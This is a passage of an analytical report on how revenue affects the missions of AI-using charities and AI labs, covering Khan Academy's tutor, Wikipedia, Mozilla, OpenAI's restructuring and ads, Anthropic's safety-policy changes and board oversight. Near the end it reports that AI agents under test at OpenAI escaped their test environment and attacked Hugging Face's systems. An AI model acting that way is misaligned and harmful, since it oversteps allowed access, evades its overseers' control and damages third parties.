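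Khan Academy has cut the price of its tutor repeatedly. In 2023 it lowered the charge to school districts from $60 to $35 per student a year, which it attributed to lower computing costs (Kelly, 2023, *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant*). Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* now lists a price of $10, including its learning platform, for districts that need no more than 1,000 licences. Its lessons remain free to individual learners, parents and teachers. In Oklahoma, donors have helped to bring the district price down to between $2 and $5 for 2026–27 (*Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience*). This reverses the usual hope that a charity's sales will subsidise its mission.

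More than 600 districts have bought Khanmigo, so the people who choose it are mostly not the ones who use it. A geometry teacher at an Indiana school that adopted it early said administrators there were keener on it than teachers. Students found it frustrating, partly because it wouldn't give them the answer, but the district's superintendent praised it for that, according to Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

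Students' reluctance to use the tutor put Khan Academy under pressure. In *Learning in the Open*, the charity acknowledged that only about 15% of students with access to the tutor engaged with it. Use was also low in the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low, and only 14.5% of students' messages in that trial contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and some students asked for jokes or essays.

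To raise use, Khan Academy redesigned the tutor to appear automatically after a mistake and to respond only briefly to students who ask for help before they have tried, rather than taking the obvious route of giving students the answers. It kept withholding answers even though this put users off, which is some evidence of commitment to teaching. However, Khan Academy gave up little by doing so, because the districts that pay for the tutor want it to withhold answers.

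The redesign may not solve the problem. In January 2026, near the end of the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. The later redesign goes further, but the trial ended too soon to test it.

Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that Salman Khan, the organisation's founder, also plans to give students "credit" for using the tutor after a mistake. A second attempt made with the tutor's help would count towards the correct answers a student needs. That may persuade students to learn from their mistakes, but it may also teach them to click through a conversation to collect the credit, which would increase use without improving learning. In the trial, students who mastered more skills made more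 progress. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for the skills mastered, students who chatted more did not make more progress. A team that tried to increase the number of chats would therefore be pursuing a poor proxy for learning.

Khan's response to the trial shows how a mission-driven organisation can present mixed results. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan accepts that students seldom used the tutor, but argues for focusing on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations rather than the 0.06 to 0.08 that the researchers reported for everyone assigned to the programme.

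The larger figure comes from the second year. Students assigned to the programme gained 0.084 standard deviations more than the others, but on average spent only 61% of their terms in the remedial sessions, partly because those who improved could leave. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14, which is the effect of a full year in the programme if students who left kept no benefit from it. If they kept some, the true effect is smaller. Khan describes the figure as the result for students who stayed all year, but Oreopoulos and Low avoided comparing only those students, because the ones who stay tend to be the ones the programme helped least.

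The licence cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring costs thousands, so even the smaller gains are worth having. The fees help pay for a service that modestly improves students' mathematics, and the lessons stay free. In that sense Khan Academy's earned income has served its purpose, although the benefit seems to have come from practice exercises rather than the AI.

Khan Academy also depends on the companies that supply its models. OpenAI's leaders approached it in the summer of 2022, hoping that it could showcase their technology, and gave it early access to GPT-4. By August 2026 it was also building classroom tools with Google's Gemini models (Carter, 2026, *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*). A second supplier should make it easier for Khan Academy to refuse a condition set by the first. But both suppliers gain from having their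 models in schools whether or not pupils learn more, so neither has much reason to press Khan Academy for evidence that they do.

### Wikipedia's paying machines and unpaid editors

The Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia, which volunteers write and anyone can read for free. The Foundation relies mainly on donations, many from readers who see an appeal on the site. Like news publishers, it is losing visits to chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly. UTS (2025) reported that human page views across the Foundation's sites fell by 8% in a year. The Foundation has warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

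Automated programs that copy Wikipedia's articles also strain the Wikimedia Foundation's servers. The foundation sums up the problem in its slides as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". It therefore sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise to companies that use its data heavily. They pay for regular copies of the data, a live feed of changes and technical support. In January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers, but did not disclose what they pay. *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* reports that Lane Becker, who runs the service, told Reuters that technology companies needed to work out how to support Wikipedia financially.

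Of the five cases, this is the one where earned income most clearly fits the purpose. The articles' licence lets anyone reuse them, including commercially, so the Foundation can't sell one company exclusive rights or put the encyclopedia behind a paywall, and can charge only for convenience. The licence also limits the price, because a company that finds the service too expensive can go back to copying the public site.

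In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) accept that charging for heavy use makes sense as a way to recover costs. They object that AI companies are turning volunteers' work into proprietary models worth billions, and call for a settlement that involves more than the Foundation and its customers. Fees from companies such as Amazon can make up for lost donations, but they can't solve the problem that worries the Foundation most, which is the loss of readers who would have corrected an article and gone on to become editors.

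In June 2025 the Foundation planned a two-week trial of AI summaries to make Wikipedia more appealing to readers. Some mobile users could see a short summary at the top of an article. Editors objected that errors in the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and that the summaries would displace introductions they had written and debated. The Foundation halted the trial within days.

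The summaries' stated aim was to make articles easier to understand, and there is no sign that anyone proposed them to raise money. But an organisation that depends on visits for donations has a financial reason to want a more convenient page, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The Foundation can't replace the editors, so they had the power to stop the summaries. Resource dependence theory is mostly about money, but its logic applies equally to unpaid work.

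### Mozilla, Google and the AI browser

The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, and it owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Its control over that company is simpler than the OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI because there are no outside shareholders. But the company depends on one very powerful customer, Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief told a US court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google supplied about 85% of that. Google's payments therefore made up roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

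The finance chief was testifying because the court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the US government wanted to ban such payments. Mozilla opposed the ban and warned that it could put Firefox out of business. An organisation devoted to an open internet was defending payments that helped to entrench a monopoly. Mozilla had a serious argument, since Firefox runs on one of the few browser engines that neither Google nor Apple controls, and losing it would also reduce competition. But Mozilla had both financial and mission-based reasons to oppose the ban, so outsiders can't tell which decided its position. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue, with limits on exclusive deals.

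Mozilla's dependence on Google gives it a reason to look for other income, but the alternatives carry their own risks. In February 2025, Mozilla removed from its website a promise never to sell users' data. It said that some laws define a sale very broadly and that it shared some data with partners to keep Firefox commercially viable. After users protested, Mozilla rewrote its new terms of use within days but did not restore the promise.

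In December 2025 Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Many users complained that they had chosen Firefox to avoid that kind of browser. Mozilla kept its plans but promised a way to turn the features off, and in February 2026 added a setting that blocks all of Firefox's current and future generative AI features. This is a reasonable compromise for people who change their settings, but most people never do, so Mozilla's defaults still determine what the majority get.

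Enzor-DeMeo also told The Verge that Mozilla could bring in an estimated $150 million by blocking ad blockers in Firefox, but that doing so would feel "off-mission". Turning down that much money would be a sacrifice if the estimate is right. It might also be good business, because ad-blocker users are a large part of Firefox's remaining audience and many would leave if Firefox disabled their blockers.

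### Who noticed, and what could they do about it?

Outsiders forced most of these changes, but some had much more power than others.

| Organisation | Who noticed or objected | When it responded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Journalists, a privacy group, a regulator | Three days after the first report | Ended data sharing |
| National Eating Disorders Association | A user of the chatbot | Within a day | Withdrew the chatbot but did not restore the helpline |
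| Khan Academy | Its own staff, then outside researchers | About three years after launch | Redesigned the tutor |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Volunteer editors | Within days | Halted the summaries |
| Mozilla | Firefox users | About two months after the announcement | Added an off switch |

Crisis Text Line ended data sharing three days after Politico's report, although its directors had known about the arrangement from the start and had put off a final decision since 2020. The report made the decision urgent. The directors could have asked the same questions years earlier, but nobody with the power to insist on an answer did.

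Wikipedia's editors had the strongest position because they were numerous, organised and hard to replace, and the Foundation discussed its plans with them in public. People who text a crisis line are anonymous, scattered and in no state to campaign. The eating disorders helpline's staff knew the service well and had a union, but the association had already decided it no longer needed their work. Firefox users can switch browsers, but most alternatives run on Google's engine, so leaving in protest weakens the cause Mozilla exists to promote.

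AI can also remove the people who would notice a problem. Helpline volunteers hear what callers need and can tell colleagues when the advice is wrong. Once a chatbot takes over, the person who asked may be the only one who sees a bad answer. At Crisis Text Line, boyd opposed automating conversations and says that the board adopted the principle of "augmentation not automation". That decision kept people in the conversations, though the same board had agreed to share those conversations with a company.

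Users and volunteers are best at catching harm they can see. Anyone could judge a screenshot of Tessa's weight-loss advice, and editors could read the proposed summaries, but a pupil can't tell whether a tutor has improved their mathematics over a year. Finding that out took a trial with thousands of test results, and until it was published, a district could easily have mistaken frequent use of the chat tool for evidence of learning.

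These cases can't show how often charities drift when they use AI, because scandal made several of them famous. Suppose that 1,000 charities offer AI services and 20 of them drift. If journalists report on ten of those 20 and only five of the other 980, then two-thirds of the charities in the news will have drifted, compared with 2% of all charities. The journalists will also have missed half the cases of drift, probably the quieter ones. The Tennessee trial is less open to this problem than the other evidence. Oreopoulos and Low registered it in advance, so others could have asked about the results even if they had been dull.

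## How have the aims of mission-driven AI labs changed as their revenue grew?

Charities such as Khan Academy can use models that others paid to develop, but a lab that trains its own models needs far more money, most of it before it has anything to sell. Donors pledged $1 billion when OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* estimates that OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing power in 2025, a rate at which those donations would have lasted less than six days.

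A lab that keeps expanding may still need investors even as its sales grow. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, and both its revenue and its computing power had roughly tripled each year since 2023. Tripling its computing power again at the same price would cost about $27 billion, more than its 2025 revenue. Investors will cover the gap only if they expect revenue to keep rising.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is in a similar position. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports $16.8 billion for the third. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, but it can meet those commitments only if its sales grow much further.

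### Did the labs reword their purpose?

*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes OpenAI's original aim as benefiting society by making its findings public and royalty-free. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with its return capped at 100 times that amount, or $100 billion. In late 2024 investors provided another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more ordinary company with no cap on profits. It did so in October 2025, with the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

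OpenAI's tax filings record some of this change. Gioino (2026) prints the wording for each year in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. There are six versions, so the statement changed five times, not six as the headline says.

| Tax years | Main content or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Benefit humanity, help the world build safe AI and share plans openly |
| 2018–19 | Dropped the promise to share plans openly |
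| 2020 | Minor edits |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
| 2022–23 | Added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Dropped "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

The word "safely" was in the filings for only two tax years, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI. The 2024 wording commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI had used almost the same words in its public charter since 2018. The missing word is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had begun to care less about safety, though Ebrahim is right that its absence makes the boards harder to hold to account.

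The removal of the phrase about financial return is more revealing. OpenAI kept the phrase in its filings for four years after it started promising investors a share of profits, and removed it only in a form released in November 2025, a month after the restructuring. The new wording formalised a change that had already happened.

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, so it doesn't file the same forms. Willison (2026) found its purpose in certificates of incorporation that another researcher had obtained from Delaware. The 2021 certificate said the purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit, which is still the purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic does better than OpenAI on this test,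 but its purpose is so broad that few business decisions would openly contradict it. Its more specific promises are in a safety policy, which it has changed a great deal.

### Advertising and the free service

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard that he thought of advertising as a "last resort". OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The following month it hired David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, to run its ad business, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*. On 31 August it announced that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and were available in more than 40 countries.

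OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) defends this as a way to help keep ChatGPT free. The service has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom can't afford a subscription, and OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is a good reason to serve them. A lab that relied only on subscriptions might keep its answers free of commercial influence but exclude most of the world.

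So far, though, advertising pays for little of the free service. The August figure is about $1 a year for each weekly user, and about a ninth of the estimated computing bill for 2025. ChatGPT was free for three years before it carried ads, while subscribers and investors covered the cost. But the free service may depend on ads to survive once investors want profits.

OpenAI needs ad revenue to grow much faster than its audience. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, when it hoped to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That is about $36 a year for each user, or 36 times the August figure. Ad revenue was also behind schedule. Even if ads had earned at the August rate since February, they would have brought in only about $550 million by August. To reach $2.5 billion, they would have had to earn almost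 six times the August rate for the rest of the year.

OpenAI can earn more from each user by showing people ads for things they want to buy. In most campaigns, advertisers already pay for clicks or results, which rewards OpenAI more for relevant ads than for long conversations. But it could also earn more by showing more ads or encouraging the kinds of conversation that advertisers value. It promises to label ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, though it also wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Because staff could raise revenue per user without helping anyone, it is a worse proxy for the mission than the number of people who get free access.

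In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in chatbots. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to prolong conversations, but said it would explain its reasons if it later changed the policy. The promise cost Anthropic little, because it earns most of its money from businesses and has comparatively few free users to support. It also helped sell Claude to people who dislike ads.

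### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's income gives it less reason to hold people's attention, but a strong reason to build the most capable model. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked lawmakers to limit the same process because of its dangers. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's operating target could conflict with its purpose at least as seriously as OpenAI's does.

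In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it can't consider their returns alone. It has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

About 30% of Anthropic's prospectus deals with risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms such as job losses and rogue AI agents appear there only as possible costs to Anthropic. The objection is fair, but it applies to any prospectus, because lawyers write these documents to warn investors of whatever could reduce the value of their shares. The emphasis on investors is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's managers care about.

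### Have money and staff moved?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. This is stronger evidence of drift than a missing word in a tax filing, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount and apparently didn't deliver it. Ebrahim cites a report by the technology outlet Platformer that OpenAI has since disbanded its "mission alignment" team as well.

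Anthropic has recently moved people in the opposite direction, reassigning dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Outsiders cannot tell how large a change this is, because neither company publishes how it divides its staff and computing power between safety and other work.

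Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers also broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. Such departures could mean that an organisation has changed its aims, or that some of its staff have become more worried while it carried on as before.

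### The promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put the protection in place in time, it would pause development.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in stages. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. That clause was in a footnote, and many people went on believing the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

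In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. It now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft by the most capable governments into the recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of non-binding safety goals.

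Anthropic (2026) said it changed its safety pledge because tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that he saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). The board approved the change unanimously.

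Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honour. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop. But a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. If the company admits high risk in a published report but carries on, this will probably not have the same effect.

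OpenAI has kept its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and EU rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, compares the two policies.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
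| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Who judges the risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly left out |

Not For Private Gain argues that the narrower document casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the broader one. But legal caution could also explain the difference, even if OpenAI's aims have stayed the same. California can penalise a company for breaking the commitments in its compliance document, so lawyers have a reason to include as few as possible. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

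OpenAI's use of the broader framework is more informative. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached critical capability, because the document didn't yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. In the summer of 2026 it found that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, but it had not updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, and on 18 August it said it would add safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The policy slowed OpenAI down, but the company was deciding on safeguards when it already needed them.

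### What have the labs given up?

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said the agreement included similar limits.

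Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, only about 4% of its revenue in that quarter. The supply-chain label was a much greater threat, because Anthropic couldn't know how many other customers it would lose. The publicity attracted new users, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that. Its refusal is therefore better evidence of commitment than its promise not to carry ads. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that OpenAI can justify such contracts more easily, because its profits can now fund the nonprofit's charitable work.

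In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No safety incident had prompted the delay, but the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

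The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods, so the later training run may start from a better position. The group expects a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. It estimates that continuing this as AI took over more of Anthropic's research would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

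Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If the delay set back all its growth by six weeks, its sales at any given date would be about 16% lower than without it. That is close to a worst case, since existing models continue to sell. A delay could therefore be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. It could also make the next model safer, which the forecast of two to three days doesn't measure.

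Investors didn't seem to expect a heavy cost, as Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This could cost more than the training delay, because a finished model earns nothing from customers who can't use it.

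OpenAI has accepted delays too. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said the company hadn't resisted. Nobody has published which models were delayed or for how long, so the cost can't be estimated.

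*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". More is publicly known about Anthropic's sacrifices than about OpenAI's, which makes them easier to assess but doesn't prove that they were larger. Anthropic's most recent sacrifices are weaker evidence because it had more than $100 billion when it made them.

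### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind relied on Google for money and computing power, so it had little to bargain with except the risk that its researchers would leave.

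DeepMind's stated aim is still to benefit humanity, but more of its work now serves Google's products. In 2023, as Google tried to catch up with ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with another research team, Google Brain. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back some research for competitive reasons. But DeepMind had also given away its AlphaFold system's predictions of protein structures, which biologists use widely, so working for Google didn't stop it from serving the public.

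Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, without announcing it. Growing sales can't explain the change, since xAI had very little revenue at the time. It was raising $6 billion from investors that May, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the change. The status places few demands on a company, so dropping it may have changed little in practice. Even so, xAI hid its decision, whereas OpenAI announced its restructuring and Anthropic explained its new safety policy.

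### Revenue, competition, government or a change of mind?

The removal of OpenAI's profit cap has the clearest cause. Investors in 2024 made their funding conditional on removing the cap because they wanted a share of future profits. OpenAI accepted partly because it needed the money to keep up with its rivals.

Revenue is also the best explanation for OpenAI's advertising. New beliefs about AI risk have no bearing on it, and nobody in government asked for it. Competition alone can't explain it, since Anthropic faced the same rivals and refused ads. The obvious difference is that Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, while OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing.

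OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework because of regulation, and probably made it so narrow for the same reason. Regulation doesn't explain why OpenAI left the broader framework unchanged for so long. The company may have been too busy releasing models or may have thought the document was good enough, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the hardest to explain. The company seems to have changed its view of how much it can do alone. It is unlikely to have decided that AI is less dangerous, because it still recommends the strictest safeguards for the industry, and Amodei now wants development to slow down. Pressure from the Pentagon is also a doubtful explanation. The new policy came out in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but it didn't concern the uses in dispute, and Anthropic refused to give way on those.

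That leaves competition and revenue, which are difficult to tell apart. Anthropic argues that a responsible lab that stopped while others continued would lose its influence over safety. Such a lab would also lose customers. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

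The two explanations predict different behaviour if Anthropic gains a clear lead. Under the new policy, it would adopt stronger safeguards even if its rivals didn't. If revenue was the real reason for the change, it would find a reason not to. The six-week delay is some evidence for Anthropic's account, since the company slowed down without waiting for anyone else. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause it had once promised.

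## Can nonprofit control, public benefit status or a trust hold an AI company to its mission?

Anthropic's managers decided to delay their next model and for how long. Governance rules matter most when managers would rather not wait. Anyone who wants to stop them then needs the legal power to do so and must be able to withstand the reaction of staff and investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each has added another layer of control. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

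### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law tells directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but not how much weight to give each. Suppose the directors can release a model now, or spend two months testing it and lose $2 billion in sales. The law protects them either way, provided they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and don't make a choice no sensible person would approve. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

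Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the PBC is listed, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's share sale therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation before the sale, at which 2% would have cost $30 billion. At the offer price of $83 that Anthropic (2026) announced, about 24,000 shares are enough. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders would need a combined stake worth more than $10 billion.

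Users, staff and the general public can't sue under these rules. Some shareholders can, but they may well want more profit rather than more public benefit, and they could equally complain that the directors had given too little weight to returns. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report or have it audited.

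Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public benefit corporation status allows directors to weigh the public interest but leaves them accountable only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. The obvious remedy is to give the decisive shares to somebody who cares about the mission, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business in 2023. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

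Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

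Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The directors still had legal control, and no shareholder could have removed them. They gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Resource dependence theory would predict this, since the engineers were much harder to replace than the directors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. The board could have acted on that view, but most of the researchers would then have worked for Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing their work.

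Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety before revenue. The directors said little about their reasons, so the staff had no specific danger to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for a new board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. A board that named a specific danger and explained it well might keep more of its staff.

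### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in October 2025. In return it made 20 commitments, known as the restructuring agreements. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) said these commitments would ensure that safety came first and that charitable assets served their intended purpose.

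The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in the company, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, merges, sells major assets or creates other shares that vote for directors. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control. These rules protect OpenAI's stated objective unusually well, since an ordinary public benefit corporation needs only the approval of its directors and shareholders to change its purpose.

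The agreements also require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. In the earlier example, directors could no longer treat the $2 billion in lost sales as a reason to skip two months of testing.

Directors could get around this rule in at least two ways. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, so directors could treat a launch date as a commercial decision. They could also argue that the company needs the $2 billion to carry out its mission, which would bring the money back into the decision. An outsider would have to see the board's papers to know whether either had happened.

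In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on each of the 20 commitments. It found clear compliance with five and presumed compliance with another eight, largely because it saw no public sign of a breach. It considered three potentially broken, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters. The coalition's doubts are unsurprising because it opposed the restructuring, but uncertainty about so many commitments is a problem regardless of who reviews them. The attorneys general can learn more, since the agreements entitle them to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and let California's attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

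One of the commitments was meant to give the public more information by requiring OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due about a year after the restructuring took effect in late October 2025. OpenAI had published none by September 2026, and it appears to have published none since.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release or require OpenAI to add safeguards. The agreements also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.

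Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had made two formal requests for delays and that the company hadn't resisted them. This is the best evidence that the committee uses its power, and it is more than most boards of hybrid organisations can show. But a company can easily accept another week of tests, and it is harder to accept a delay that lets a rival get ahead. OpenAI hasn't said whether either request risked that.

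In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee's power to halt releases couldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The committee is also supposed to oversee how the company develops models, but it isn't publicly known whether staff had told it about earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

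The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend on others for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Under the agreements, the company must supply the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs. This saves the Foundation money, but the committee may then rely on the company for help in supervising it.

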